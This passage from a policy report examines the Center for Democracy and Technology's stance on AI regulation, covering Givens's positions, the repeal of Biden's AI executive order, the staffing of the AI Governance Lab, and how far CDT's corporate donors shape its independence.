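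CDT's standard reply is that government should do both or, as Bankston put it to the IAPP in 2023, "walk and chew gum at the same time." That October, Givens asked for legislation on the biosecurity risks of frontier models, which fits that view, although the request took up only part of one sentence in a four-page statement. But Congress has found it hard to do either. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), while the White House and AI executives settled for a voluntary accord. If Congress can pass only one bill, someone has to choose its priorities, and in 2023 Givens would have started with consumer harms.

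The two camps' demands overlap. On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of advanced AI. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). CDT did not sign, though groups decline to sign letters for many reasons. The signers said companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules, which is close to what Givens told the Senate about self-certification three years earlier.

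They differ more over what should happen when a system fails. An employer can stop using a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected, so even a problem found a year late can be partly remedied. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the harm can't be undone. The ARI letter therefore calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them, and for standards that government can enforce. Givens also wanted assessment to begin during development, but in her October statement she didn't say whether a frontier model that did badly should be kept off the market. CDT's AI Governance Lab has done more detailed work on that kind of question. In articles published in September 2026, it supported outside assessment in principle but doubted that current tests are good enough.

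### From the repeal of Biden's order to the midterms

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. The R Street Institute's *Trump's New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden's Bureaucratic Mess* welcomed the change as a return to a more prudent policy. Givens, who also wrote about the repeal for Barron's that month, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." She meant the reports and recommendations that agencies had produced on subjects such as cybersecurity, education and public benefits, which anyone could still build on.

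That was true of the reports, but the order had also required companies to submit their safety test results to the government, and IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* noted that this requirement ended with the repeal. The requirement mattered most to people worried about frontier AI. Unlike a published report, it was useful only while it was in force, because it covered each new model.

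Civil rights remained Givens's starting point. In a February 2026 Washingtonian interview, *We Must Regulate AI, a Tech-Policy Expert Says*, she called this century's struggle for civil rights "a technology fight" and said she had formed that view as a young lawyer.

Her emphasis had changed by November 2026, when she joined Hendrix and two other advocates to discuss the midterms, in which Democrats had won sweeping victories. Asked what would endure from the election, she began with the cost of living, and said concern about it came from a feeling of being "deeply disempowered" by an economy and a government that weren't working for people. She said Americans kept hearing that AI would transform the country while lawmakers did nothing, and that people distrusted institutions and the companies and wanted governments to act.

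In 2023 she had mostly described trust as a product of good rules, which would let businesses and the public adopt AI with confidence. Three years later, she was treating distrust as a reason for governments to act. This is probably a stronger political argument, since it doesn't require anyone to show that regulation increases sales, but it is harder to reconcile with her older claim. Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society told the same panel that people are "very anti-AI," and voters who feel that way may want less AI rather than more trustworthy AI. A law written to satisfy them could be designed to slow the technology down.

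## Staff, funding and independence from AI companies

CDT takes money from several of the companies whose AI it wants governments to regulate, and both people it hired to start the AI Governance Lab had worked at one of them, Meta. Whether this compromises CDT's independence depends on whether independence is judged by its funding, where its staff come from and go to, or the positions it takes. A group could criticize Google while relying entirely on Google's money, or refuse corporate money while employing only people who hope to work at Google.

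### Who does the AI work

Before joining CDT, Miranda Bogen studied bias in Meta's products, first as an outside critic and then as an employee. As a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, she co-wrote a study showing how Facebook's ad delivery could lead to biased outcomes, according to Broadband Breakfast. An advertiser picks an audience, but Facebook decides who within it sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond, so a job ad meant for everyone can end up mostly in front of men. At Meta, she worked on large-scale efforts to measure and reduce bias in the company's products, according to her biography at ITIF, a Washington think tank.

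Kevin Bankston returned to CDT in 2023 as a senior adviser. He had spent almost a decade at EFF, where he led advocacy on internet and cellphone surveillance, before becoming CDT's senior counsel and free expression director. Between his two periods at CDT, he ran the Open Technology Institute, another Washington advocacy group, and directed AI policy at Meta, according to the IAPP.

The Lab's first leadership team also included two people already at CDT, research fellow Gabriel Nicholas and senior technologist Hannah Quay-de la Vallee. Amy Winecoff joined as a technologist, and in 2024 the Lab hired two fellows, Chinmay Deshpande and Ruchika Joshi. Sabrina Shih, a fellow in 2025–2026, had been at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where she researched ways to verify what frontier AI companies do, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Sabrina Shih*. She had also developed assurance services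 for organizations adopting AI. In late November 2026, Bogen still led the Lab and had also become CDT's chief technologist.

In mid-2024 the Lab had four outside advisers, whom CDT listed with their jobs at the time:

- Deb Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation
- Dave Willner, a fellow at Stanford who had run trust and safety at OpenAI
- Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence
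- Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download

They advised on the Lab's priorities as well as its research. They served in a personal capacity rather than on behalf of their employers, but that doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Hugging Face, for example, has a stake in any rule about who may publish a model.

### Who has left

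The two vice presidents who ran CDT before Givens arrived both left within months, Lisa Hayes in June 2020 and Chris Calabrese in September. Those dates come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Center For Democracy And Technology*, which list officers and the best-paid staff. Michelle Richardson, who directed privacy work, and Avery Gardiner, the general counsel, appear for 2020 but not for 2021. Emma Llansó, the head of free expression, and Mallory Knodel, the chief technology officer, last appear in 2022.

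A name can drop off such a list because a colleague got a raise, so these departures are probable rather than certain, but the overall turnover is clear. Of the eight paid staff on the 2020 form, only Givens and Gregory Nojeim, who runs the surveillance work, are also on the 2024 form. The eight on the 2024 form include Bogen and Bankston, with salaries of about $171,000 and $165,000.

Nicholas, a member of the Lab's first leadership team, later worked at Anthropic. Two members of that team had come from Meta.

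Meta hired Bogen after she had helped expose a fault in its advertising system, so her career doesn't fit well with the obvious worry that advocates will go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. But companies may prefer critics whose criticism they can use. An advocate who knows how to measure a bias is more useful to a product team than one who thinks the product shouldn't exist. Even if the prospect of a job doesn't reduce the amount of criticism, it may therefore favor the kind that a company can act on without giving anything up.

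The board has industry ties as well. In its profile *Center for Democracy and Technology*, the conservative site InfluenceWatch counts large technology companies among CDT's biggest donors. InfluenceWatch noted in an older version that Julie Brill, a board member, was a deputy general counsel at Microsoft, and that a Microsoft lobbyist and Google's public policy chief sat on CDT's advisory council, which is separate from the Lab's committee. Brill was CDT's treasurer until October 2024. Another director, Bruce Mehlman, shares his name with a consulting firm on the donor list. The 2024 board also had members from civil rights work, including Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance.

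### Who pays

The tax filings show how CDT's finances changed around Givens's arrival. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 2020 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 2021 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 2022 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 2024 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 16.0 |

CDT's expenses are a better guide to its size than its revenue. Revenue varies from year to year partly because nonprofits generally record a grant when the funder commits to it, even if the money has to last for years. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* lists typical grants: $750,000 in 2023 for 36 months and $1.2 million in 2025 for 38 months.

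Adjusted for inflation, CDT spent about as much in 2024 as in 2019, the year before Givens came. Its spending rose by a little over a fifth over that period, as did US consumer prices. The 53% rise in expenses between 2020 and 2024 exaggerates CDT's growth during the AI boom because 2020 was a low year.

CDT spent more of its money on people, with salaries rising from about $3.4 million in 2019 to $5.4 million in 2024. CDT's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) gave the team's size as 30, and Intellispect, a site that repackages tax data, puts it at 48 in December 2023. The second number probably includes everyone who worked there at any point in the year, so the team likely grew less than the two figures imply.

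CDT's *Financials* breaks down its U.S. income for 2024. Foundations supplied 56% ($5.8 million), corporations 24% ($2.5 million), events 10% and individuals 3%. The remaining 7% was mostly cy pres money (class-action settlement funds that courts direct to nonprofits) and donated legal work. The shares are approximate because the figures are unaudited and total $10.5 million, against $11.3 million on the tax form. The corporate share may also be too low, because companies often sponsor nonprofits' events. If all event income came from companies, their share would be 34%.

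CDT groups its donors into bands by size of gift. In 2024, Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000. OpenAI gave at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere all build general-purpose AI models. Counting only the minimum for each band, they gave a total of $1.27 million, or 12% of the year's income. OpenAI and Anthropic, both newer AI companies, together gave less than $125,000, or about 1% of income. TikTok, a donor in earlier years, isn't named on the 2024 list, though a few donors are anonymous.

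Some foundation money is also tied to the technology industry. Another donor in the top band was the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Meta's chief executive founded with his wife.

CDT's net assets would have covered about nine months of spending at the end of 2020 and nearly 22 months four years later. Some of that is probably grant money for later years or particular projects, which CDT can't use to fill a gap left by corporate donors. Still, it could survive a break with Google far more easily than when Givens took over. Losing $2.5 million a year would still hurt, since that pays for roughly 15 employees at CDT's level of spending.

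CDT says that its financial supporters have "no influence or control" over its projects or priorities. But its gift policy lets donors restrict a gift to a purpose, and CDT will respect the restriction if it fits its own mission and priorities, as the conservative Washington Free Beacon reported in *NBC News Cites TikTok-Funded Expert To Slam 'Authoritarian' TikTok Ban*. If a company gave $200,000 for work on government surveillance, CDT could hire someone who wrote sincerely and never showed the company a draft. CDT would still end up doing more work on what governments do with data than on what companies do with it. General grants like Packard's don't have this effect, because CDT decides how to spend them.

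Public Knowledge, another Washington technology group, limits any single corporation to 10% of its annual budget. The same rule would have capped each corporation's giving to CDT at around $900,000 in 2024. Outsiders can't tell from CDT's donor list whether Google or Meta gave more than that, because the top band has no upper limit. CDT could settle this with almost no effort by publishing the exact amounts its largest donors gave.

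### Where CDT has agreed with its donors

The sharpest published criticism of CDT's funding concerns TikTok. In March 2024 the House passed a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. CDT had signed a letter calling the bill "censorship—plain and simple," and NBC News quoted CDT's Kate Ruane opposing the bill. The Washington Free Beacon pointed out that the NBC article didn't mention TikTok's gifts to CDT, which were $50,000 to $100,000 in 2021 and $100,000 to $500,000 in 2022. CDT didn't respond to the outlet's request for comment, so the only response available is its general statement about donors.

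NBC's readers should have been told about TikTok's gifts to CDT, but the gifts are unlikely to have bought CDT's opposition to a ban. CDT organized against the Communications Decency Act on free speech grounds in the 1990s, long before TikTok existed. A ban would also have helped Meta and Google, which run competing video services, and each of them gave CDT more in 2024 than TikTok had in either year.

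InfluenceWatch notes that CDT has also campaigned for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't favor some traffic over other traffic. Many of the web companies that fund CDT supported it too, but AT&T and Verizon, which also fund CDT, fought net neutrality rules.

CDT counts among its achievements helping to draft Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Google and Facebook didn't exist yet, so critics can't attribute CDT's original position to their money. Both companies went on to build enormous businesses under the law and later became two of CDT's largest donors. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them. This would matter even if nobody at CDT changed their mind, because a group whose views suit rich companies can hire more people than one whose views don't, and lawmakers then hear from it more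 often.

### Where it has opposed them

CDT has repeatedly taken positions on AI that its donors would dislike. *Risky Business* examines five companies, four of which (Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic) were 2024 donors. The fifth, xAI, isn't named on the donor list. When three donors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, endorsed outside testing, the Lab warned that badly designed rules could protect AI companies more than people.

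CDT has also opposed its donors over state law. In March 2025, Google and OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. CDT argued in its December 2025 newsletter that Congress should keep rejecting such preemption. In her 2023 Senate statement, Givens had left open whether states should be free to go further than the federal government.

In September 2026, CDT joined the ACLU and the AI Now Institute in opposing a provision of the proposed CLARITY Act that would let companies waive financial regulations for AI. Visa, American Express and Intuit, which might want such waivers, all donated to CDT in 2024.

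This is decent evidence that companies aren't paying CDT to stay quiet about them. It is weaker evidence that staff don't avoid the proposals that would cost donors most, because a paper nobody proposed leaves no record. The audits and discrimination rules that Givens asked for in 2023 would have cost the donors money but left their businesses intact. An organization that was careful around its funders might ask for the same things as one that sincerely thinks AI is useful and needs rules, and CDT's record doesn't show which it is.

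### What the access is worth

In their 2023 interview with the IAPP, Bogen and Bankston defended their industry experience, saying they had gained knowledge to pass on to other advocates and learned how to help people inside companies influence their leaders.

The claim about knowledge is well supported. The Lab's playbook for responsible AI staff draws on people who had led such teams and would have been hard to write without them. The Lab also points out that a company can satisfy a vague testing rule with whichever test is easiest, which is the kind of thing people learn by watching a company decide how to comply.

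There is less evidence for the claim about influence. Neither Bogen nor Bankston gave the IAPP an example of a Meta decision that someone like them had changed. Three years later, Bogen said that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to back them up. The same is probably true of outside advisers, including former employees of those companies.
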